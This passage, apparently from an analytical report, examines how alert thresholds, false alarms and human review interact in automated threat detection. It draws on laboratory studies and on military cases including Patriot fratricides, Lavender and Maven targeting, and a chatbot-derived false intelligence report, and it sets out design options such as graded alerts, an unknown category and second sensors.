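| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 33% | 38% | 9.9 |

People who knew the predictive values went along with the detector when it gave no alarm far more often than either of the other groups. With the more accurate detector they did so 91% of the time, against 80% for those who knew the overall accuracy and 60% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Across both detectors, the group given hit and correct rejection rates also had significantly lower total scores than the other two. The three groups found threats about equally well, so the difference in scores came mainly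 from the joystick task, which people had more time for when they trusted the absence of an alarm.

Telling participants the hit and correct rejection rates may have worked so badly because they misread the figures. Someone who takes "69%" to mean that the detector is right 69% of the time when it gives no alarm will check many of those trials, although it was actually right in 92% of them. Converting one figure to the other requires the base rate, which these participants had to guess, and a calculation that most people find hard even when they know the base rate.

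The groups did not differ significantly in how often they acted on an alert without checking. Du and colleagues thought every group checked too much, because they treated the predictive value as the ideal share of alerts to accept. On this view, if 54% of alerts are correct, people should accept about 54% of them.

This standard is questionable. An operator does not know in advance which 54% of alerts are correct, so accepting that share at random is only probability matching. Checking also made sense under the task's scoring. With the less accurate detector, 11 of the 24 alerts were false, and anyone who reported all 24 unchecked would score nothing in the detection task on those 11 trials. Checking could earn five points on each, though it would lower the joystick score somewhat. When a system has a low threshold, the best approach is to trust it when it is silent and check its alerts,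 and the people who knew the predictive values came closest to doing this.

Every group in the experiment received some figure, so the results can rank the three kinds of information but can't show that each is better than none. The experiment may also understate the advantage of predictive values. When threats are much rarer than 30%, the hit and correct rejection rates differ even more from the predictive values, and the system is silent more of the time.

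### More trust without better decisions

In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the kind of figure people were given changed what they did but had no significant effect on the trust they reported. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people judged hostile intent with help from an aid that was right 87% of the time. An explanation of the aid raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but it made no difference to how often participants agreed with the aid when it was wrong, which was 71% of the time.

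Pharmacists responded in a more complicated way to information about uncertainty. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 30 pharmacists to check pictures of filled medicine bottles with an AI aid. The aid had a low threshold for rejecting a bottle. In 100 trials it rejected 22 of the 24 wrongly filled bottles, but also 16 correctly filled ones. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of the aid's certainty about which drug was in the picture.

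Pharmacists with the chart trusted the aid more at the end, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The reported *p* value of .04 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. From trial to trial, pharmacists with the chart lost more trust than those without it when the aid approved a wrong drug. They also lost some trust when it correctly rejected one, whereas those without the chart gained trust. A plausible reason is that the aid looked unsure when it made these correct rejections. Designers who show uncertainty beside each alert should therefore test how people respond to true alerts with low certainty, which will be common when the threshold is low.

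*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also found no benefit from giving people feedback meant to bring their trust into line with an aid's performance, though it did find benefits from making the aid more transparent. These studies tested the disclosure of reasons or uncertainty, not of a threshold, so they are only indirect evidence about telling operators how a system is tuned. They still give an organisation good reason to judge a briefing by its effect on decisions. A useful briefing leads operators to reject more false alarms without rejecting more true alarms, which a trust questionnaire cannot measure.

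### What an operator needs to know

An operator needs to know the current setting, the reason for it, how often alerts are correct where the operator works, and who can change the setting. None of these experiments tested all four together, but each piece of information addresses a problem that has already appeared.

The setting is easiest to understand as counts. A briefer at the airbase might tell the crew that the software flags about 95 of every 100 drones and 36 of every 100 light aircraft. Du and colleagues cite research in which people reasoned more accurately with such counts than with probabilities. But from the setting alone, the crew would have to work out what an alert means. They would also need to hear that, if drones are as common as expected, about 3 in every 100 alerts are correct, and only about 1 in every 1,300 unflagged aircraft is a drone.

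That predictive value has to come from local, recent data. If the crew in one sector checked 300 alerts last week and found 9 drones, the best estimate is 3%, although a true value from about 1.5% to 5.5% would fit the same record. The estimate is sound only if the checks established what each object was. A unit that has just arrived will have no record and can only use a range. With the mine-detection software at its high setting, for example, 0.4% of boxes would be correct if one image in 1,000 held a mine, and 16% if one in 20 did. That range is wide, but it is less misleading than the 79% from the balanced test.

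A crew told only that 97% of alerts are false may well stop answering them. Explaining that the designers chose to accept false alarms because a missed drone could kill people can help prevent this. There is some workplace evidence that such understanding matters. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied experienced British railway signallers who supervise software that sets routes for trains. They observed the signallers for 90 minutes each in four signalling centres and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire.

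Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent a system is, but among the signallers, understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust. Balfe and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who were told why a system might make mistakes kept trusting and using it. The signallers' software was highly reliable and had run for decades, so the finding about them may not apply to a system whose alerts are mostly false. But the study looked at professionals doing their normal work, which few studies of trust in automation do.

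The explanation should include the assumption behind the low threshold, that somebody will check each alert before anyone fires. Otherwise the crew may conclude from the danger of a missed drone that every alert is too serious to doubt. A crew that knows the assumption can also recognise when it has failed. If alerts arrive faster than people can check them, the low threshold is no longer justified, and somebody with authority over the setting needs to know.

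This is why the crew must know who that person is. Without anyone to ask, a crew that cannot keep up may mute the alerts. The crew also needs to hear about every change when it happens, even during a shift, since the mine experiment suggests that people unaware of a new setting drift along with it. The officer who receives 20 alerts from the crew needs the same information, as well as how many alerts the crew discarded and what it checked before passing on the rest.

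## False alarms and unchecked alerts in military operations

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the software reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and nobody corrected it in time. John Hawley calls the losses "incidents waiting to happen" in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and he led the U.S. Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

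### Many friendly aircraft and few missiles

A Patriot battery's radar follows each object in the air as a track. The crew or the software labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The software also sorts tracks by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radar signals). It uses fixed rules rather than rules learned from data, but a broad rule can still cause more false alarms, as a low threshold does.

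How much the crew has to do depends on the setting. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot's settings with those of Aegis, the Navy's ship-based system, which does a similar job.

| Patriot setting | What the software does | What the crew does | Closest Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track and its data | Judges the track and gives it an identity | Manual identification |
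| Automatic identification | Gives the track an identity | Decides whether to engage | Identification doctrine |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies and ranks threatening tracks | Must approve firing | Auto SM doctrine |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at tracks that meet set criteria | Can stop the engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles during the invasion. Nine were against real missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong. Friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, which works out to one wrongful shoot-down for every 20,500 sorties. Even a rate this low made a large share of the engagements wrong, because friendly sorties far outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

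If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, and each sortie counts as one track, the cost formula implies that a battery should fire only on evidence at least 4,500 times more typical of a missile than of a friendly aircraft. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad, the figure falls to about 450, still far more than a rough match in speed and direction can provide.

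The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The rules of engagement allowed the battery's crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's descent matched these criteria. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

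An operator probably approved the Tornado engagement. Kahn and her co-authors write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification, while the battery that later hit the F-18 was in automatic mode. If an operator did approve it, the Tornado case had every kind of fault: the criteria were too loose for airspace with many friendly aircraft, the most useful piece of data was missing, and the crew's review added almost nothing to the software's classification.

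### How the second look failed

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a check without giving up the speed of automatic mode. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

The F-18 was shot down under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile where there was none. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker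 searched for the missile and found the F-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

Nobody at the battery had looked at the F-18 and judged it to be a missile, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. Stricter classification criteria might have rejected the false track, but his account does not show whether they would have. The review was more clearly flawed, because it depended on an order that meant "get ready" in one mode and "fire" in another, and the person giving it had lost track of which mode was set.

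An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The two views are partly compatible. The evidence may well have been on the screens, but a crew trained to react quickly and trust the system is poorly prepared to look for reasons to stop.

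### What Hawley blamed

Patriot's automatic mode came from an earlier system called Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and a miss would have had enormous consequences. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among civilian and friendly aircraft, where the chance of confusing one track with another is much greater. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use it.

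That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when batteries had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles faster than a person could manage. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shoot-downs, and the Army came away very confident. Hawley warned about crews' trust in automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the Army instead reduced operator training and crew experience. Kahn and her colleagues report that by 2002, official guidance described automatic engagement as the default.

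Hawley's main complaint is that crews qualified by carrying out drills correctly, not by working out whether the software had identified a track correctly. Operators who learn only the drills can handle only the situations in them, so they fail in the same unusual cases as the software. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

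He had been making this argument for more than a decade before 2003, so he may have been inclined to see the incidents as proof of it. But he had written down his prediction beforehand, and official reviews reached similar conclusions. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills", and in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The Defense Science Board described a chain of human and machine failures, which suggests that training was not the only cause.

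Hawley calls for better courses, but he also thinks people are very bad at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect them to supervise a complex system reliably. If he is right, longer training would reduce the problem without removing it. The general who asked for his help had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when crews met a situation they had not practised.

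After the F-18 incident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries now needed specific permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain it. Within about two weeks, Patriot had gone from firing with too little checking to being of little use against its main threat. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done.

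### Aegis and a more sceptical crew

The Navy has put people in a stronger position. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is running automatically. Kahn and her co-authors quote a 1991 training manual warning sailors that the IFF equipment may be faulty. Hawley found that Patriot crews lacked this kind of doubt.

However, sailors who doubt their equipment can still be quick to fire. Under the manual, they should send aircraft to look at a contact that gives no IFF reply, but if time is short and no correct reply comes, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This too is a low threshold, although a person applies it. Because a missing reply counts as evidence of hostility, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder would be taken for an enemy.

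In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that later analysis found the system had worked correctly and had identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They expected an attack and misread the data as showing one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier.

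The main problem on the Vincennes was therefore the crew's own false alarm, not the threshold or the data, and trusting the software more would have helped them. This complicates the lesson from Patriot, because a navy that trains its sailors to doubt the software also has to make sure they notice when it is right. The two systems' records do not show which service has the better approach, because shoot-downs of this kind are rare, ships and land batteries face different traffic, and nobody has published how many wrong alerts each kind of crew rejected.

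The most recent Aegis case is also hard to classify. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A Navy investigation released a year later found that the ship had mistaken friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles. It faulted the captain's decision to fire and criticised how little the ship had trained with the rest of the carrier group. These findings do not establish that anyone deferred to an alert or that a threshold was too low, so the incident is not a clear example of automation bias.

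### Lavender and the cut-off for a suspected militant

Air-defence crews learn quickly when they have shot down the wrong aircraft, but staff who choose people and buildings to bomb often get no such feedback. The most serious allegations about unchecked alerts concern the selection of bombing targets.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described software that Israeli intelligence allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham relied on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, which +972 also shared with the *Guardian*, according to Fortune (2024). In an interview with Abraham, Democracy Now! put the number of people marked at up to 37,000.

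According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The cut-off varied. One officer said the number of names kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another said the developers had used the term loosely when training the system and included civil defence workers among the examples of militants. Raising the cut-off would not correct this training error, because the software would give high scores to the wrong people.

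The officers put the error rate at about 10%. They said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and that the army then approved wide use of the list. This figure is the share of alerts that were false, and it needs several cautions:

- A sample of 300 with 10% errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 14%.
- The checkers presumably compared Lavender's output with other Israeli intelligence, so a mistake in that intelligence would not show up as an error.
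- The figure holds only for the cut-off in use when they took the sample.

The moving cut-off matters most, because lowering it adds names that are wrong more often than the average. Suppose that the first 20,000 names are 90% correct and that a lower cut-off adds 17,000 more, of which only 70% are correct. The list would then contain about 7,100 wrong names, or 19%, while staff might still quote the 10% error rate from the original sample. Even if the error rate stayed at 10%, a list of 37,000 would wrongly include 3,700 people.

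The allegations centre on how reviewers handled these names. Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which one officer says people often served only as a "rubber stamp", typically spending about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was male. The army did not require them to thoroughly examine the basis for the software's selections or the raw intelligence. Checking a target's sex catches some errors, since the officers believed the armed groups had no women in their military wings, but it does not catch the misidentification of a man who shares a militant's name or now uses a militant's old phone.

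Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or 62 hours for each of 100 analysts. Ten minutes may still be too little to decide whether to kill somebody, but the comparison suggests that the alleged pace was partly a policy choice. If commanders told reviewers that a short look was enough, the fault lay in the procedure rather than in automation bias.

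According to The Conversation, a second system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly monitored people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. A strike would reach the intended person only if both systems were right. If, for example, Lavender was correct about 90% of people and the location alert about 80% of arrivals, only 72% of strikes would reach a militant who was at home. Abraham's sources said that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside. An error rate for identifications also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died when the identification was correct.

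In a statement to the *Guardian*, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it might attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

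The military and the officers agree that analysts used software to bring together information about suspected militants. They disagree about whether the software scored people and whether staff treated its output as an identification. Several officers gave overlapping accounts, which makes them harder to dismiss, but the military has not published the scores, the sample or any record of reviewers' decisions that would settle the matter. The military's statement sets out its rules, but evidence that those rules exist would not by itself refute the officers' accounts of the first weeks of the war. If the officers are right, the review was the main failure, and it needed more care because the training labels were loose and the cut-off shifted.

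### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the U.S. military's main software for planning strikes. Palantir built it. It draws on satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and more recently on language models such as Anthropic's Claude. It can suggest targets and help staff rank them. The United States used it in the war with Iran that began in late February 2026.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports claims by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has written a book on the subject. She said that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. The account does not define "processing", which could mean anything from displaying an object that might be worth a look to preparing a target for a commander's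 approval.

Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many teams can work in parallel, so each reviewer may have longer than that per target. But if the number of reviewers stays the same, they have a fifth as much time for each target as before. Language models might save some of that time by summarising documents, though a reviewer who reads only the summary has not checked the documents.

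A commentary in War on the Rocks makes a similar calculation, dividing 24 hours by the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This probably understates the total time spent reviewing each target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the military compiles lists of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise them, and that people review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Many of the sites that American forces hit on the first day must have come from such lists. The 86 seconds is therefore a better measure of the pace of decisions than of the time anyone spent on a target.

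Air Force Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Both numbers are well below 5,000 a day. The 5,000 figure seems to describe Maven's capacity rather than the number of targets that people approved or attacked.

Manson's most direct evidence about review is the story of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. The story fits the laboratory findings on automation bias, but it is one man's experience. Whether it was misuse depends on how often the flagged targets were right and whether anyone checked them after he clicked.

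The best-known performance figures for Maven predate the war. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. These figures describe image recognition before the language models arrived, and they give little information about false alarms. GZERO Media gives no error rate for the version the military used in 2026, but it reports that the military knows the models tend to flatter users and invent facts, and lacks sufficient fixes.

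The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, and nothing in Manson's account contradicts this. She is concerned that the steps before that decision now move too fast for people to verify them. So far, the large increase in volume is a claim by a well-informed reporter, and weaker review is plausible but unmeasured. Nobody outside the military can say whether the system was badly tuned without knowing the threshold or the share of correct alerts.

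### Errors that no threshold would have prevented

In late February 2026, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Many critics blamed AI, but Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said people were at fault. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and analysts had apparently listed the whole compound as a military target and not updated the entry. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even Iranian business listings mentioned the school.

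Later reports changed one part of this account. Albergotti wrote that analysts had either missed the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found systems that did not exchange data and an intelligence analyst's note that others had missed. According to Business Today, which cites Bloomberg, the analyst had recorded the school years earlier in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. So an analyst had noticed the school, but the warning never reached the people who approved the strike.

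This was mainly a failure of data, and secondarily of review. No alert threshold could have prevented it, because the compound was listed as a known target and did not need a high score. Software that relied on the same old entry would have made the same error, quite possibly with greater confidence. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can compare images and search public sources quickly. That may be true of a system connected to those sources, but the military's tools were not connected to each other. His sources also did not know whether anyone had requested the computer-vision review that can detect changes in a site. Air Force Times reported that there was still no official answer to inquiries about whether a person had verified the target.

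*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes another false alarm that had nothing to do with a threshold. In the spring, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the U.S. military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials took a closer look and called off the operation.

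Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and drew the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Commanders were used to relying on reports in this format, so a guess that needed checking reached them as if it were established fact.

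Adjusting the chatbot to flag fewer ships as suspicious might have reduced the chance of this error. But the commanders still would not have known that the claim came from a chatbot, so they could not have discounted it for that reason. The main fault was the analyst's failure to check the claim, which the format then hid from everyone else. The later review narrowly caught the error, perhaps because boarding a ship takes longer to prepare than firing a missile.

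The story relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets.

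## Designing alerts and human review together

A crew can know exactly how its software is tuned and still receive more alerts than it can check. Designers can also change the alerts and how people review them. They usually start by choosing the threshold that best balances hits and false alarms for the software alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* that a different threshold works better when a person monitors the alerts.

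Sorkin and Woods modelled the software and the operator as two detectors with partly overlapping evidence, so some of their errors coincide. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the software's alert threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could greatly improve performance by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

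### One threshold for the software and the crew

Suppose the airbase crew has time to check 1,000 alerts and takes them in no particular order.

| Setting | Alerts | Drones among all the alerts | Drones among the 1,000 alerts the crew checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch 95% | about 3,670 | 95 | 26 |
| Neutral threshold | about 1,650 | 84 | 51 |
| Threshold raised until there are 1,000 alerts | 1,000 | 75 | 75 |

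The highest of these thresholds misses the most drones when the software works alone, but it brings nearly three times as many drones to the crew's attention as the 95% setting. This difference disappears if the crew checks the highest-scoring alerts first, because the top 1,000 tracks are the same at all three settings. The order of alerts on the display can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

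Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very strict thresholds often leave most warnings false. If the airbase software used a threshold so strict that it missed half the drones, about 82% of its alerts would still be false.

Low thresholds can also work well with a human monitor. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots on a tracking task similar to flying while an imperfect system warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. In one experiment the system made as many misses as false alarms, and in the other it made four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second system, but they were more accurate and did better at the tracking task. However, about 72% of the second system's on-off alerts were correct, so its threshold was less extreme than the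 airbase's. The experiments support a moderate bias towards false alarms, at a level where the pilots could still deal with the alerts.

### What one reviewer can achieve

Now suppose the crew does review every alert at the 95% setting, and that a reviewer passes on 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. The table shows what reaches the officer who decides whether to fire, and what would reach the officer if a second and a third reviewer, with the same pass rates, each checked the alerts the previous one passed on.

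| Review | Drones passed on | Light aircraft passed on | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | about 3,580 | 2.6% |
| One reviewer | 86 | 358 | 19% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 77 | 36 | 68% |
| Three reviewers with independent errors | 69 | 4 | 95% |

After one reviewer removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, four out of five remaining alerts are still false. For 90% of the remaining alerts to be correct, a reviewer who forwarded the same 86 drones could forward only about 10 aircraft, or 0.3% of the false alerts. That is close to the limit of one in 360 that the 95% setting already implies if shooting down an aircraft is as bad as missing a drone.

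A reviewer who passes on 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones has a d′ of about 2.6. In the simple model with two normal curves, this reviewer could make 90% of the passed alerts correct by being stricter, but would then reject nearly three-quarters of the real drones. Reaching 90% while keeping the 86 drones would take a d′ of about 4.1, which requires much better evidence.

Reviewing all 3,670 or so alerts takes about 20 hours at 20 seconds each, or 61 hours at a minute each. A reviewer who achieves the 90% and 10% rates in a minute may well do worse in 20 seconds. Later reviews take much less time, since the second reviewer would see only 444 alerts. But the gains in the table depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes, and two people who look at the same blurred image are likely to be wrong about the same aircraft.

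An organisation also needs to know whether its reviewers are affecting the result. Douer and Meyer propose measuring a person's causal share in a decision as *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the person's choice and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains given the software's output. The ratio is 0 if the choice always follows the software and 1 if the two are unrelated. In two laboratory experiments, people's measured share correlated strongly with the share that Douer and Meyer's model predicted.

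The measure could show that a reviewer is simply approving what the software recommends. A high value does not mean the review is good, though, because a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would score 1. Douer and Meyer also conclude that when software is far better than the person at telling threats apart, the person's share will be small, whatever their formal role. A reviewer therefore needs evidence or knowledge that the software lacks.

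### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely it is to be correct. Systems that issue graded alerts, called likelihood alarm systems, use several thresholds instead of one and give each band of scores its own colour or message. At the airbase, designers could split the alerts at the 95% setting into bands by adding thresholds at scores of 1.5 and 2.5.

| Alert | Drones | Light aircraft | Share correct | Time to check at a minute each |
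|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: score above 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 34% | 1.5 hours |
| Amber: score from 1.5 to 2.5 | 38 | 600 | 6% | 10.6 hours |
| Yellow: score from 0.355 to 1.5 | 26 | about 2,920 | 0.9% | 49 hours |

A crew that checks the red alerts first and then the amber ones can find 69 drones in about 12 hours. Finding the other 26 takes another 49 hours. Without the colours, the display would present a 34% chance and a 0.9% chance as the same thing, even though the software already had the information to tell them apart.

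*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested graded alerts on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each flagged container. They had no way to check the container and were also doing arithmetic. Every system had a d′ of 1.7 and flagged 68 of 100 containers, and 43% of the flagged containers were faulty. The researchers told the students how often each kind of alert was correct.

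| System | Alert | Share correct | Alerts that students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they left unrepaired did not fall significantly, although that was the more safety-relevant error.

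Ignoring the yellow alerts was sensible in the experiment, because both kinds of error lost two points. At the airbase, a crew that did the same would leave 26 drones unexamined. A colour that helps people rank alerts also gives them a reason to skip the lowest group, so designers who add a yellow level need to decide who or what will check it.

Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation for the advantage of three levels. The students may have treated yellow as green, which would have turned the system into an ordinary one with a higher threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Merkel and Wiczorek in which raising the threshold on a one-level system improved compliance without affecting the overall number of misses. If that explanation is right, a better single threshold would provide some of the benefit of graded alerts, as Sorkin and Woods would expect.

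Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from grading alerts by adding a "maybe" level. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, the added level sped up responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was hard. They cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues that found nearly the opposite, with graded alerts helping people on the monitored task when tracking was difficult. The graded system in the experiment with 12 pilots was slightly worse at telling conflicts from non-conflicts (a d′ of about 1.15 instead of 1.33), which may have hidden a small benefit. Graded alerts seem most likely to help where people would otherwise respond to alerts at random. A busy operator may not benefit from another signal to interpret.

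### An "unknown" category

Software can also label an object "unknown" when its score is too ambiguous to support either answer. A yellow alert still suggests a threat, whereas "unknown" prompts the operator to get more information, such as a radio call or a camera image. This works only if the software's confidence estimates are reliable. Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* describes Army-backed work on neural networks that accurately report how certain their outputs are, with target recognition as one intended use.

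The safety of an "unknown" label depends on how the crew must treat the contact if time runs out before it is identified. Under the 1991 Aegis manual, sailors were to treat such a contact as an enemy, and applying that rule here would turn every unresolved "unknown" into a threat. Treating them all as harmless would let some drones through. Designers also have to keep the category small. At the airbase, putting every amber and yellow alert into it would give the crew nearly 3,600 unknowns and save no work unless another sensor could resolve most of them.

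### A second source of evidence

A second sensor could check each alert before a person sees it. Suppose an infrared camera with its own classifier confirms 95% of the drones that the radar software flags, but only 10% of the light aircraft. If the crew sees only confirmed alerts, it reviews about 90 drones and 358 aircraft, which takes seven and a half hours instead of 61. If the reviewer again passes 90% of the drones and 10% of the aircraft, about 81 drones and 36 aircraft remain, so 69% of the passed alerts are correct.

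These figures assume that the three sets of errors are independent. If most of the radar's false alarms are small, fast aircraft, and the camera also mistakes these for drones, the camera might confirm half of the false alarms instead of a tenth. The crew would then have about 1,790 false alarms to review. Two classifiers trained on the same images may also fail on the same objects, so a second model is a weaker safeguard than a sensor that measures something else.

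Requiring agreement also adds the second system's misses to the first's. In this example the camera misses about five drones, and it would miss more in fog. Designers could instead notify the crew when either system raises an alert, which would catch those drones but increase the workload. They could also use the camera only to rank the radar alerts, so that every radar alert stays on the crew's list.

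People and software can also contribute different evidence. *On Human Perception and Automatic Target Recognition* (Williams, Couillard and Dugelay, 2014), a paper from NATO's maritime research centre, presents strategies for combining the skills of operators and algorithms when they search sonar images. The mine-hunting students described earlier worked from the same images as their software and gained nothing from it, even though its d′ was 2. A sensible balance gives the software the many routine comparisons and gives people the cases where they have information it lacks, such as a ship's plan or a pilot's radio message.

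### Showing the evidence before the verdict

Reviewers who see the software's alert first may look for reasons to agree with it. Designers can instead show the image or track data, record the reviewer's provisional judgement, and only then show the software's result. The reviewer can still change the answer, but the organisation has a record of both the reviewer's independent judgement and the software's result.

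Having people answer before they see the AI's verdict is not enough to stop them from deferring to it. Participants in the drone-warfare experiments by Holbrook and colleagues answered first and still reversed most of their identifications when a robot disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first, but they resisted wrong advice better. Neither study compared this order with showing the verdict first, so neither establishes how much answering first helps.

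If the reviewer's queue contains only flagged objects, the reviewer knows the software's verdict from the start. Mixing in one unflagged object for every flagged one would hide the verdict but double the number of checks. Using the mixed queue for only a small sample of alerts would add fewer checks, and its main purpose would be to measure how well reviewers judge without the software's help.

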